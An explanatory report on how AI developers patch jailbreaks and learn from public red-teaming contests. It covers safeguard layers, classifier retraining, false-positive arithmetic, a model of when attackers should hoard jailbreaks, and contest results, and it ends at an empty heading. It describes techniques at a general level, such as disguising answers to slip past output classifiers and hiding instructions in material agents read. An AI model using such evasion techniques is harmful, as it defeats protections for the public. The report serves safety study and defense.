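# How AI Companies Weigh Patching Jailbreaks Against Learning From Them in Public

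## What is a jailbreak, and what can a company do when it learns of one?

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets it to do something its safeguards are meant to prevent. Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions, write software and carry out tasks for users. Their developers do not want them to help anyone make a chemical weapon or break into a power company's network, so they train the models to refuse such requests and add filters and monitoring. The term "safeguards" covers all of these measures.

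No developer has yet made a model that resists every jailbreak attempt. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing at the UK government's AI Security Institute, reported a 100% success rate against the leading models. Jailbreaking them took from about ten minutes for some harmful content to five hours for help with biological misuse. Newer models are still vulnerable. In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, put the chance that a single attempt would get chemical-weapons help at 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Attackers can try repeatedly, which raises their chance of succeeding at least once.

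A company that learns of a jailbreak can keep quiet about it and patch it, which means changing something so that the known technique stops working. It can also learn from jailbreaks by inviting outsiders to attack the model, collecting what they find and letting them publish some of it. How much these two approaches conflict depends on the kind of jailbreak and how the safeguards work.

Jailbreaks differ most in breadth, from narrow ones that work on one or a few forbidden requests to universal ones, where a single technique works across a wide range. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gives the example of the "Do Anything Now" prompt from ChatGPT's early days, which users could attach to almost any question, whether about hacking, weapons or sex, and get an answer. There is no agreed threshold for calling a jailbreak universal.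 CNAS requires only that it work on many different requests, while the testing nonprofit FAR.AI, in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), requires success on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one domain, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. By FAR.AI's measure, a technique can be universal for hacking and useless for everything else, so calling a jailbreak universal does not by itself show how much of a model's protection has failed.

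### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

People often confuse jailbreaking with prompt injection. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", objected to this in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing* (2024). By his definitions, a jailbreak subverts a model's own safety filters, while a prompt injection attacks an application built on a model by mixing untrusted text with the developer's trusted instructions.

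NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes jailbreaks from indirect prompt injections by who is attacking. A jailbreak comes from the model's own user, who wants an answer the developer has ruled out. In an indirect prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in a web page or document that the model will later read, and the user is often the victim. Usage is not settled. Pillar Security, a security vendor, notes that OWASP and MITRE ATLAS, two standard catalogs of security threats, classify jailbreaking as a type of prompt injection.

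The attacker in a jailbreak is a customer with an account, whereas in an indirect prompt injection the company and its user are on the same side. A jailbreaker's requests also pass through the company's servers, so the company can watch that customer, block them or ask them for help.

### The layers of safeguards

Developers stack several safeguards because each one sometimes fails. Anthropic calls this "defense in depth" in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which is about a model the company released in June 2026 with strict limits on cybersecurity help.

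Safety training is the innermost layer of defense. After a model has learned from a huge body of text, developers train it further on examples of good refusals and on ratings of its answers, until it declines dangerous requests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, describes its members' practices in *Frontier Mitigations* (2025). According to that report, safety training changes a model's surface behavior but not its underlying capability. The model therefore keeps its dangerous knowledge, and a jailbreak can draw it out.

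A classifier is a separate, usually smaller AI system that checks requests to the model or its answers and blocks the ones that look dangerous. The simplest kind is an ordinary language model instructed to flag harmful text, which is easy to set up but adds cost and delay to every request. A purpose-trained classifier takes longer to build, but it is cheaper to run and can stop an answer partway through. Some developers also use probes, which are very small classifiers that read the model's internal activity instead of its words. Probes cost almost nothing to run, but developers generally have to retrain them for each new version of the model.

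Both of these layers act before the user sees an answer, while log review happens afterwards. Staff and automated tools search stored conversations for patterns that the live classifiers missed. The Frontier Model Forum recommends this partly because it helps developers find gaps in their classifiers. It also requires the company to keep conversations that users might prefer it to delete. Human reviewers handle ambiguous cases better than software does, but they are slow and too few to read everything.

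If a company sees in its logs that someone is attacking the model, it can ban the account. The person can then open another one, which is one reason companies also limit access in advance. They can verify identities, cap the number of requests or reserve some abilities for customers they trust. Anthropic, for example, sells Fable 5 to the public and gives a small group of vetted organizations Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards.

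These layers change at different speeds. A company can ban an account, tighten an access limit or lower the score at which a classifier blocks a request by changing settings, which is technically feasible within hours. Retraining a probe can also be quick. A full classifier takes longer. In June 2026 Anthropic announced a new one, aimed at a single reported technique, 18 days after the US government had acted on the report, and some of that time was spent reviewing the evidence with officials. Safety training is slower still because it changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and the company has to test the new version again. To keep a model from learning the dangerous material at all, the company has to filter the training data and train a new model.

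The usual patch for a jailbreak is a change to a classifier. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic has promised to start putting preliminary measures in place as soon as its staff confirm the severity. The crudest measure is to switch the model off, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 for more than two weeks that June after a government order.

### How a jailbreak patch differs from a software patch

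Developers can fix an ordinary software flaw by correcting the faulty lines of code, after which the same attack fails every time. A language model has no such lines to correct because it learned from examples when to refuse and when to answer, and the boundary it learned is approximate. More and better examples make the boundary more accurate, but as CNAS explains, no model generalizes perfectly from its training data, so the boundary will always be wrong in some places.

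A patch has to cover much more than the reported prompt, because someone whose prompt stops working will reword it, and a model that refuses a plain request may still comply with the same request in another form. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that training against known jailbreaks can become a repeating cycle of fixes and workarounds and may miss novel attacks, but it still regards the practice as a baseline defense.

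How hard it is to write a patch that generalizes is disputed. Google has said that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, reply that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. FAR.AI likewise found that every weakness in its July 2026 tests belonged to a known class of attack for which a defense already existed. Gleave runs FAR.AI, so the two sources are not independent, but the test results do support their view. With the same automated toolkit, an attacker could find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that worked across every domain tested, on SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 for an estimated $58. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000. Some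 companies had evidently fixed weaknesses that others had not. Google may still be right about the hardest cases, since Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks allows for some that exploit a fundamental capability of the model and will take a long time to patch.

A jailbreak patch often makes a model less useful to honest users, because a classifier processes only the text of a request, and a security engineer and a criminal may type much the same thing. A good software patch usually has no such effect. A harmless request blocked by mistake is called a false positive. Anthropic's new classifier of June 2026 stopped the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Refusals alone are therefore a poor measure of safety. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which introduced a safety index in December,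 scores models on how well they balance refusing harmful requests with answering harmless ones.

A jailbreak patch is easier to deploy than a software patch, at least for a hosted model, which runs on the company's own servers. Software vendors have to wait for customers to install an update, but a new classifier on a hosted model protects every conversation as soon as the company turns it on. Attackers can also sometimes learn how to exploit a software flaw by studying the patch, whereas outsiders see only the classifier's refusals, not the classifier itself.

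None of this helps with an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. The developer can publish a safer version, but the old copies keep working on machines where the company's classifiers, logs and bans have no effect. People who have the weights don't need a jailbreak, because they can retrain the model to remove its refusals, as NIST notes. Davies estimated that open-weight models are about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

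### The safety margin

The owner of an imperfect classifier can choose which kind of mistake it makes more often. Anthropic deliberately biases Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers towards false positives, and explains the decision with a diagram that is also a good guide to how serious a jailbreak is.

Requests about computer security fall along a line from harmless to harmful. Debugging and installing updates are at the harmless end. Tasks that serve defenders and attackers alike, such as searching a program for vulnerabilities, are further along, and requests for ransomware or for sabotage of a water plant are at the harmful end. Anthropic starts blocking before requests become ambiguous, among those that are probably benign, and calls the harmless or nearly harmless requests it blocks the "safety margin". Row A of the diagram shows an ordinary margin, and row B shows the much wider one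 that Anthropic chose for Fable 5, knowing it would frustrate users.

The remaining rows show jailbreaks. In row C, a minor jailbreak gets a request past the classifiers, but the request lies inside the margin, so the user obtains something very unlikely to do harm. In row D, a narrow jailbreak allows only one specific harmful behavior. Anthropic rates most narrow jailbreaks as low to moderate in severity because an attacker can do only a limited amount with one. In row E, a universal jailbreak unlocks an entire class of harmful behavior with a single prompt.

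The margin gives the company time to respond, because when someone breaks through its outer edge, the company learns that a technique works before it has produced anything dangerous. The drawback is that honest users have requests refused every day. The diagram also leaves much to Anthropic's judgment, since the company decides where the margin ends and real harm begins. At the end of June 2026, it placed every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by then in the minor category. A few days earlier, CNAS had called the severity of the best-known one "contested". A common scale would make such disagreements easier to settle. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reported in November that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed one, modeled on the ratings security teams use for software flaws.

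### A hole to close and an example to learn from

When a company learns of a jailbreak, it can patch the weakness. It can also learn from the attack, which its own staff had not thought of, by using it to train classifiers, test the next model and look for similar weaknesses. Anthropic's plan for protecting its models against weapons-related misuse depends on both. The plan is to make the system harder to jailbreak, detect the jailbreaks that happen anyway and, in Anthropic's words, keep "iteratively improving our defenses".

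Patching a jailbreak can limit what a company learns from it. While the technique still works, the company can see from its logs who has it, what they want from it and how far they get. Once a classifier blocks it, the logs hold only failed attempts, and the people behind them move on to something that the company may not recognize. Engineers can still run the reported prompt against an unpatched copy of the model in the laboratory, but they can no longer observe how other people use it. For a breach of the safety margin, that loss might be a reason to watch for a while before patching. For a universal jailbreak that yields help with biological weapons, it is hard to see what a company could learn that would justify the wait.

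Publishing the example creates a different problem, since attackers can read it too. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who want much more disclosure than companies now allow, agree that it is unsafe to post a powerful jailbreak publicly before it is patched. One of the four criteria in Anthropic's draft scale is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A jailbreak scores zero on this criterion if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential and the maximum if it is already public. Publication can therefore make a jailbreak more severe on this scale even if the model hasn't changed.

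Jailbreaks only partly fit the security community's long-held view that disclosing software flaws helps defenders more than attackers, because defenders learn what to fix. Only Anthropic can patch Claude, so most readers of a published jailbreak can do nothing to protect themselves. Researchers working on defenses and other developers whose models have the same weakness can put it to good use, but they may not need the exact prompt. CNAS treats publishing a technique and publishing a prompt as different degrees of exposure.

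AI companies have borrowed the vocabulary that computer security uses for finding and reporting flaws. Red-teaming is attacking a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay for reports of flaws, on terms the company sets. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the vendor first and publishes after a fix or after an agreed period of secrecy, known as an embargo. A non-disclosure agreement, or NDA, is a contract that forbids participants from revealing what they found. A safe harbor is a promise not to sue or ban people who test a system in good faith. Jailbreak hunters particularly need that promise because probing a model for harmful answers breaks the developer's usage policy, so the company could otherwise ban the person who reported the problem.

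## What does patching a jailbreak quickly achieve, and what does it cost?

A quick patch stops people from using a known jailbreak, and a well-made one also stops most variations on it. Training the new classifier is cheap. The main drawback is that it also blocks some users' harmless requests.

### From one example to a new classifier

By 2024, attackers had publicly broken some of the strongest defenses within hours of their release. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Rapid Response* that developers stop relying on a perfect defense and instead watch for new jailbreaks and block each one, along with similar ones, soon after it appears.

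Developers start with a few jailbreak prompts that worked. They have a language model work out the strategy behind each one and write many more prompts that apply it to other harmful requests, a step called jailbreak proliferation. They then train the classifier further on the original prompts, the generated ones and harmless requests, which keep it from learning to block everything that looks vaguely similar. They adjust the score at which the classifier blocks, test the new version and deploy it.

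To measure how well this works, Peng and colleagues tested six published jailbreak strategies against three language models, each with a classifier screening its inputs. They generated 1,000 variants per strategy to retrain the classifier, then attacked again with new prompts. Some used the same strategy and others used an altered version of it, as an attacker might after a patch. With only one real example of each strategy to learn from, the retrained classifier cut the success rate of same-strategy attacks by 99.6% and of altered ones by 93.6%.

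Much of the improvement came from the generated variants. When the researchers retrained the classifier on the examples alone, about 12% of all the attacks still succeeded, compared with about 1.3% when they used the full set of variants. They also tried a cruder fix, having a language model write text-matching rules to filter out prompts like the known ones. Rules written from a single example cut the success of familiar attacks more than 15-fold, but they lost far more of their effect against altered attacks than the retrained classifier did.

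### How far a fix generalizes

The altered attacks in that experiment still closely resembled the ones the classifier was trained on. The researchers had also prepared them in advance, whereas a real attacker sees which prompts fail and adjusts.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a more realistic test. The company split about 16,000 prompts from human red-teaming by date, trained a classifier on variants of the earlier half and tested it on the later half. Attack success fell from 11% to 0.53%. This is better evidence than tests on scripted variants because the later prompts were whatever people thought of next. But those people were attacking the old classifier, so the test doesn't show how long a patch lasts once attackers start working around it.

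A jailbreak detector gets worse if nobody updates it. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) covers 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Weekly retraining cut the overall miss rate from 4% to 0.3%, with 0.1% of harmless prompts wrongly flagged. The detector labeled its own new training data, so nobody had to read the prompts. This works only while attacks change gradually, because a detector that fails to recognize a new kind of attack will label it harmless and train on the mistake. The study may also understate how fast jailbreaks change, because many of its prompts came from a website where users voted on jailbreaks, and the researchers sampled the popular ones most often.

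Detection drops more sharply when attacks are unfamiliar. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) found that Llama Guard, an openly available classifier, caught 72% of plainly worded harmful prompts but far fewer when they were disguised in a way its training hadn't covered. One remedy is to keep generating new attacks and training the classifier against them before anyone else thinks of them. In *DARWIN* (2026), a classifier built this way caught an average of 95.0% of unsafe prompts across nine benchmarks, more than any of the classifiers it was compared with. It still missed an average of 5%, and attackers can try again after a failed attempt.

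More training data can't fix every weakness. An earlier Anthropic system had one classifier for the user's request and another that judged the model's answer without seeing the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two classes of attack that got past this system and replaces it with a classifier that reads the request and answer together. Red-teamers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the old design and 2 in 226,000 against the new one. The new rate is about half the old one, but two vulnerabilities are too few to be sure of the size of the improvement. After further changes, testers spent more than 1,700 hours on the final version without finding a universal jailbreak, though experts using automated tools had found some for an intermediate version.

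Even when a defense fails, it can force attackers to use techniques that make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues measured this with two attacks of the kind that evaded the old system. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on a test of graduate-level science questions, but 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other. Because the loss depends on the technique, attackers can look for ones that do less damage to the answers.

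Patching known jailbreaks may not stop experts from finding new ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company used over 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks of its GPT-5.6 models. With the safeguards on, the best jailbreak it found worked on 10% of a set of hacking tasks, and after further fixes it worked on none. Over several rounds, human experts at the UK's AI Security Institute reported universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks and OpenAI improved its defenses, but the experts found more in every round, often within hours. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each reported technique before launch, but the institute expects more testing to turn up similar ones. Its testers could see the classifiers' verdicts and the safety monitor's reasoning, so an ordinary attacker would probably need longer.

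Making a jailbreak take hours longer is still worthwhile. Davies, who works at the institute, compared two models released six months apart. His team broke the older one in about ten minutes with an attack that was already public, while the newer one took more than seven hours. He credits the difference more to the companies' targeted investment, including separate classifiers, than to general gains in the models' intelligence. He also expects attacks to become more sophisticated as defenses improve, as they have throughout his team's two years of testing.

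### The arithmetic of false positives

Suppose that a company handles 100 million requests a day, of which 100 are real attacks using a new jailbreak. These numbers are invented for illustration. The company deploys a patch that stops all 100 attacks and wrongly blocks an extra 0.1% of harmless requests:

0.001 × 99,999,900 ≈ 100,000 harmless requests blocked per day

The company blocks about 1,000 harmless requests for every attack it stops. Attacks are so rare that this happens even with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the same figure Cunningham and colleagues used as a target when setting several of their classifiers. Raising the patch's detection rate from 95% to 100% would stop five more attacks a day, while halving its false-positive rate would spare 50,000 harmless requests.

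Whether the patch is worth it depends on what the attackers want. Preventing even one of the 100 from getting real help with a nerve agent easily outweighs 100,000 refusals, but if they all want the model to swear, the patch does more harm than good.

Better engineering can reduce mistaken refusals. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version of the company's classifiers withstood thousands of hours of attack but refused too many harmless requests. An updated version added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate, and Cunningham and colleagues brought the rate down to 0.05% with their 2026 system. At the imaginary company, those rates would mean 380,000 and 50,000 refusals a day. But improvements like these take months of research, and a company rushing out a patch has to use the classifier design it already has.

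False positives also affect some users much more than the average rate suggests. When Anthropic tested its rapid retraining method in 2025, the false positive rate on a set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thought that adding more harmless biology to the training data could probably fix this. Until then, the classifier would often flag biologists' harmless questions, while most other customers would never notice it.

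Making a classifier strict is much quicker than making it precise. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the several weeks the company then spent rewriting the classifier's rules, consulting experts and retraining. The update, announced in August, cut blocked biology requests by about 85%, but professional work in fields such as virology and toxicology stayed blocked. The company's hurried cybersecurity patch in June had likewise interrupted ordinary coding more often.

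Companies can reduce the harm that false positives do to users. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, a less capable Claude model answers instead, so a false positive often results in a worse answer rather than a refusal. OpenAI lets users retry blocked requests on weaker models. It needs an option like this because its cybersecurity safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those for earlier models. Companies can also warn users in advance. In June, an Anthropic spokesperson discussing a different set of restrictions on Fable 5 told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives as the company refined its classifiers against new threats.

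A company can also decide to allow no extra false positives. Peng and colleagues set the retrained classifier's blocking threshold so that its refusal rate matched the original system's, and in their tests refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly. They concede that this was partly because the classifier's training and test conversations came from the same collection. On less familiar traffic, a company that keeps its refusal rate fixed may have to let more attacks through.

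### When an attacker should use a jailbreak

So far the attackers have used their jailbreaks as soon as they found them. An attacker might gain more by waiting for a more capable AI model, but the jailbreak could stop working first. The July 2026 essay *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* sets out a simple model of this choice.

Let Δ be the number of months the attacker waits. The chance that the jailbreak still works halves every h months, so after the wait it is 2^(−Δ/h). The jailbreak is worth 1 unit if used today and gains another unit each time AI capabilities double, which happens every τ months, so its value after the wait is 1 + Δ/τ. Multiplying the two gives the expected value of waiting:

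U(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ)

A little more waiting adds value at a rate of 1/τ per month, but the attacker loses a fraction (ln 2)/h of the total value per month as the jailbreak's chances decline. The best moment to attack is when the gain and the loss are equal, which is also where the derivative of U is zero:

1/τ = ((ln 2)/h) × (1 + Δ/τ)

Solving for Δ gives the best delay:

Δ* = h/(ln 2) − τ, or zero if that is negative

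The essay sets τ to 4.3 months, the doubling time that the nonprofit evaluator METR has found for the length of software tasks AI can complete. The table shows the results for several half-lives.

| Half-life of the jailbreak (h) | Best delay | Chance it still works by then | Expected value, compared with using it today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | none | 100% | 1.0 times |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 60% | 1.2 times |
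| 12 months | 13 months | 47% | 1.9 times |
| 24 months | 30 months | 42% | 3.4 times |

Attackers should use a jailbreak immediately if its half-life is less than about three months. At six months, waiting is better by only about 20%, so a modest reason to hurry would make immediate use the better choice. Attackers have a strong incentive to hoard jailbreaks only when they last a year or more.

The half-life in this model measures how long an unused jailbreak keeps working. A company that patches attacks only after seeing them in its logs does little to shorten it. Faster patching reduces what an attacker gains from each jailbreak, but if it reduces the gain by the same proportion today and next year, the attacker's best delay before using the jailbreak stays the same. To make hoarding unattractive, a company has to write patches that also block techniques it has never seen, or find the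 hidden techniques itself through red-teaming and bounties.

Hoarding also makes a company's logs misleading. If good jailbreaks last a year, the most calculating attackers hold theirs back, so the company sees mostly amateurs and techniques not worth saving, and its safeguards will look stronger than they are. If jailbreaks last less than three months, attackers have no reason to hold back and the logs are more representative. A company that quickly shortens how long jailbreaks last might see a burst of attacks as people use up their stores, and could mistake this for a failure of its new defenses.

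This all assumes that attackers plan ahead. The essay's author thinks it reasonably likely that some well-funded groups are stockpiling jailbreaks, as others do with software exploits, but gives no direct evidence. Many jailbreakers publish at once for the attention, and criminals may need money now. If an attacker discounts future gains by 5% a month, the best delay becomes 1/((ln 2)/h + 0.05) − τ. For a six-month half-life, it falls from 4.4 months to about 1.7. An attacker may also not have to choose between attacking now and waiting, because if a company is slow to notice attacks, the attacker can use the same jailbreak now and reuse it on the next model.

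Linear growth in value is also a guess, as the essay acknowledges. If the value doubled with each doubling in capability, the expected value would be 2^(Δ/τ − Δ/h). An attacker would then use any jailbreak with a half-life under 4.3 months immediately and hold a longer-lived one indefinitely. If the value instead stopped growing after one doubling, an attacker would never wait more than 4.3 months, however long the jailbreak's half-life. The three-month threshold is approximate, but under all three assumptions an attacker has no reason to wait when the half-life is short.

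### The case for leaving a jailbreak open

A company that watches a working jailbreak for a while might uncover a group of linked accounts and ban them together, or learn that people want the technique for something its staff had not considered. It would also collect variants of the attack.

Collecting more variants of a jailbreak is the weakest reason to delay a patch. In Peng and colleagues' experiments, more real examples improved the patches, but one example and a supply of generated variants achieved most of the reduction in successful attacks. Learning who uses the jailbreak and what they want is a better reason to wait, although a company can still do some of this after patching. The new classifier flags each attempt, so the company can see which account made it and what it asked for. But the company loses the rest of the conversation, which would have shown what the attacker planned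 to do with the answer.

A company can also use a delay of a day or so to test the patch. Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system in "shadow deployment", where a classifier evaluates live traffic without affecting what users see. A company that tests a patch this way can count the false positives before they affect customers, and also get a list of accounts using the jailbreak.

At the imaginary company, each day of delay lets 100 attacks through and spares 100,000 harmless requests. That could be a good trade if the jailbreak produces only rude jokes, and the company might reasonably wait until the next scheduled update to fix it. For anything dangerous, the decision depends on how much an attacker can do before the fix arrives. Peng and colleagues warn against relying on rapid response alone where a single answer could cause serious harm.

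In its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic assumes that an amateur would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. If so, a patch within a few days would interrupt the project. The company says it is unsure of this, since someone might get a usable plan in a short session and carry it out without further help.

Companies have less time to patch a jailbreak that helps with cyberattacks. OpenAI expects a serious attack to take dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model, but an AI agent can get through those without a person typing each request. In tests by the AI Security Institute, GPT-5.6 Sol completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 7 of 10 attempts. The simulated network was simpler than a real company's and had no active defenders. Even so, a jailbreak that let criminals use this ability for two weeks would give them time for many attacks.

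### How long fixes take, and how long jailbreaks last

Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report gives the most detailed public figures on the speed of patching. Creating a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, but deploying it could add days, so most of the delay comes after training. Anthropic said it could often adjust existing classifiers within 1 to 10 days, and allowed weeks to months for attacks that required a new kind of defense. These figures are the company's estimates of what it could do, not records of how long particular fixes took. The Fable 5 patch of June 2026, announced 18 days after the government acted, is a rare case with public dates.

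OpenAI says it has a rapid response team but doesn't give its response times. It says in its system card that four private red-teaming organizations got access to GPT-5.6 on June 3, 2026, and that it dealt with all their findings before launch. The card is dated July 9, so those fixes took about five weeks at most. OpenAI made them before the public could use the model, when a delay exposed nobody to harm.

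There is even less evidence on how long jailbreaks survive. In 2025 Anthropic predicted that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak for weapons questions would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. If each such jailbreak lasted five days, a new one could appear every 25 to 50 days. For software, the timing essay cites an estimate by Ablon and Bogart that zero-day exploits, which use flaws the vendor doesn't yet know about, survive for a median of about five years. With a half-life that long, attackers in the timing model would wait almost seven years, which is implausible when AI products change every few months. Still, some jailbreaks outlive the models they were made for, such as the public attack that Davies' team used to break a model in ten minutes. The essay also notes that very common techniques sometimes work on new models.

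Companies could publish when they received each report and when they fixed the jailbreak without revealing how it worked. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organization to collect reports and publish how long fixes take for each model. They say developers currently set their own timelines and don't guarantee that they will act on a finding. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to SpaceXAI, then called xAI, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

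## What do companies learn when they invite the public to attack their models?

In an open contest, anyone may attack a model, often for prize money, and the host records every attempt. This attracts people no company would have thought to hire. The top player in the early contests run by Gray Swan, an AI security company, was a lawyer from Melbourne (Kahn, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, 2026).

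Many of the largest contests have tested prompt injection rather than jailbreaking. Their results show how easily an attacker could hijack an AI system that someone else is using, which is only indirect evidence about whether a user could get a model's help with a weapon.

### The first contests

HackAPrompt, a 2023 competition run by researchers at the University of Maryland and elsewhere, mainly tested prompt injection. Each of its ten challenges gave a model an ordinary job, such as translating English into Spanish, and contestants had to make it output "I have been PWNED" or reveal a hidden key instead. The organizers chose harmless goals so that software could check for success and nobody would generate anything dangerous. Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues reported in *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023) that contestants beat nine of the ten challenges within days, even though the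 organizers had believed their setups were robust. Nobody solved the tenth, which accepted only emojis. Contestants also found at least one technique that was new to the organizers.

Contestants built defenses as well as attacks in a 2024 contest at SaTML, an academic conference. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (2024) describes how teams first tried to stop a model from revealing a secret string in its instructions, then tried to extract one another's secrets. The contest was closer to prompt injection than to jailbreaking.

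The hacker convention DEF CON hosted a much broader exercise in 2023. SeedAI, AI Village and Humane Intelligence organized it, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, and 2,244 people took part. *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data* reports 17,469 conversations, about eight per person. The models came from nine developers, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Participants' goals included producing political misinformation, extracting stored credit card numbers and getting a model to claim to be sentient, according to CyberScoop.

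Many of the flaws that participants found at DEF CON were not jailbreaks. *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security* mentions caste discrimination against a job candidate and a reference to a 28th amendment to the US Constitution, which has only 27. Cody Ho, a Stanford student, entered five times and achieved two of the four winning scores.

In 2024 the DEF CON organizers moved further from jailbreaks. *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024), from Georgetown University's research center CSET, explains that participants examined a single model with Inspect, a testing tool from the UK's AI Security Institute, and practiced formally reporting the model's flaws. In CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, a prizewinner describes the aim as finding flaws missing from the model card, a document that sets out what a model is supposed to be good at. A company could learn from this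 where its documentation was wrong, but not much about how its safeguards would hold up against a determined attacker.

Gray Swan's first contest, in September and October 2024, tested jailbreaks and drew about 10,000 submissions against 25 models. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that contestants broke some open models from Chinese developers within minutes. Models from companies that had invested more in safeguards, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, took many hours, but skilled contestants could usually break those too within about a day.

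### Anthropic's week-long demonstration

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by its new classifiers. Participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons, and an automated grader compared each answer with one from a model that had no safeguards. Two days in, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to get through all eight questions and $20,000 to the first to do it with a universal jailbreak.

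Nobody got past Anthropic's classifiers in the first five days of the demonstration, but four participants did in the last two. One used a universal jailbreak. Anthropic judged another participant's jailbreak to be borderline universal because the participant had to supply parts of one answer and change the jailbreak substantially for some other questions. Anthropic paid all four. If the demonstration had ended after five days, the company would have reported a perfect result for the same classifiers.

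Some of the most successful attacks disguised the model's answers so that the classifier checking them failed to detect the content. Anthropic's 2026 redesign addresses a weakness of this kind. The company also found faults in its grader, which had refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% of those for one question.

An earlier paid test of the classifiers had counted only universal jailbreaks as successes. Willison (2025) objected that a technique that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. The public demonstration supports this objection. Anthropic counted 339 participants, and its chart shows 339 people passing the first question, so apparently every participant it counted got at least one answer that the classifiers should have blocked.

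### Contests on AI agents

The next big contests targeted agents, models that can use software tools and act on a user's behalf. Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute ran one in March and April 2025, with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the sponsors. The 22 models included several unreleased ones, so their developers could learn of weaknesses before launch. Contestants made more than 62,000 successful attacks and broke every model repeatedly.

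*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) calls all of these attacks prompt injections, but there were two kinds. In direct attacks, which resemble jailbreaks, contestants played the agent's own user and tried to make it break its rules, for example by writing malicious code or disclosing another patient's medical records. In indirect attacks, they hid instructions in material that the agent would read while working. Indirect attacks succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct attacks in 5.7%, so the combined rate of 12.7% greatly overstates how often users could make an agent misbehave.

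Gray Swan's *Machine-in-the-Middle Challenge*, held in late 2025, was also closer to jailbreaking. It offered $100,000 in cash and prizes for using coding agents to hack into computer networks.

Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, which began at about the same time, tests only hidden instructions. Contestants have to make an agent do something harmful and keep its reply from revealing the attack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that success rates in the first round ranged from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants did not know which model they were attacking, and most models drew a similar number of attackers, so a company could compare itself fairly well with its rivals. The developer's training methods seemed to matter more than the model's capability, and more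 capable models were not reliably harder to break.

The table compares the contests whose main figures are all public. The last column shows the prize money per attempt.

| Contest | What it tested | Participants | Attempts | Prizes | Prize money per attempt | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HackAPrompt, 2023 | Mainly prompt injection | over 2,800 | over 600,000 | $37,500 | 6 cents | Schulhoff and colleagues |
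| Gray Swan's first contest, 2024 | Jailbreaks | 631 | 100,000 | $40,000 | 40 cents | Gray Swan |
| Anthropic's demonstration, 2025 | Jailbreaks | 339 | over 300,000 | $55,000 | 18 cents | Anthropic |
| Agent contest, spring 2025 | Direct attacks and indirect prompt injection | almost 2,000 | 1.8 million | $171,800 | 10 cents | *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* |
| Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, late 2025 | Indirect prompt injection | 464 | 272,000 | $40,000 | 15 cents | Dziemian and colleagues |

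This data is cheap, even allowing for staff and computing costs, which the table leaves out. Anthropic's participants spent about 3,700 hours attacking its classifiers, and the company paid them roughly $15 an hour on average, though most received nothing.

### The contests of 2026

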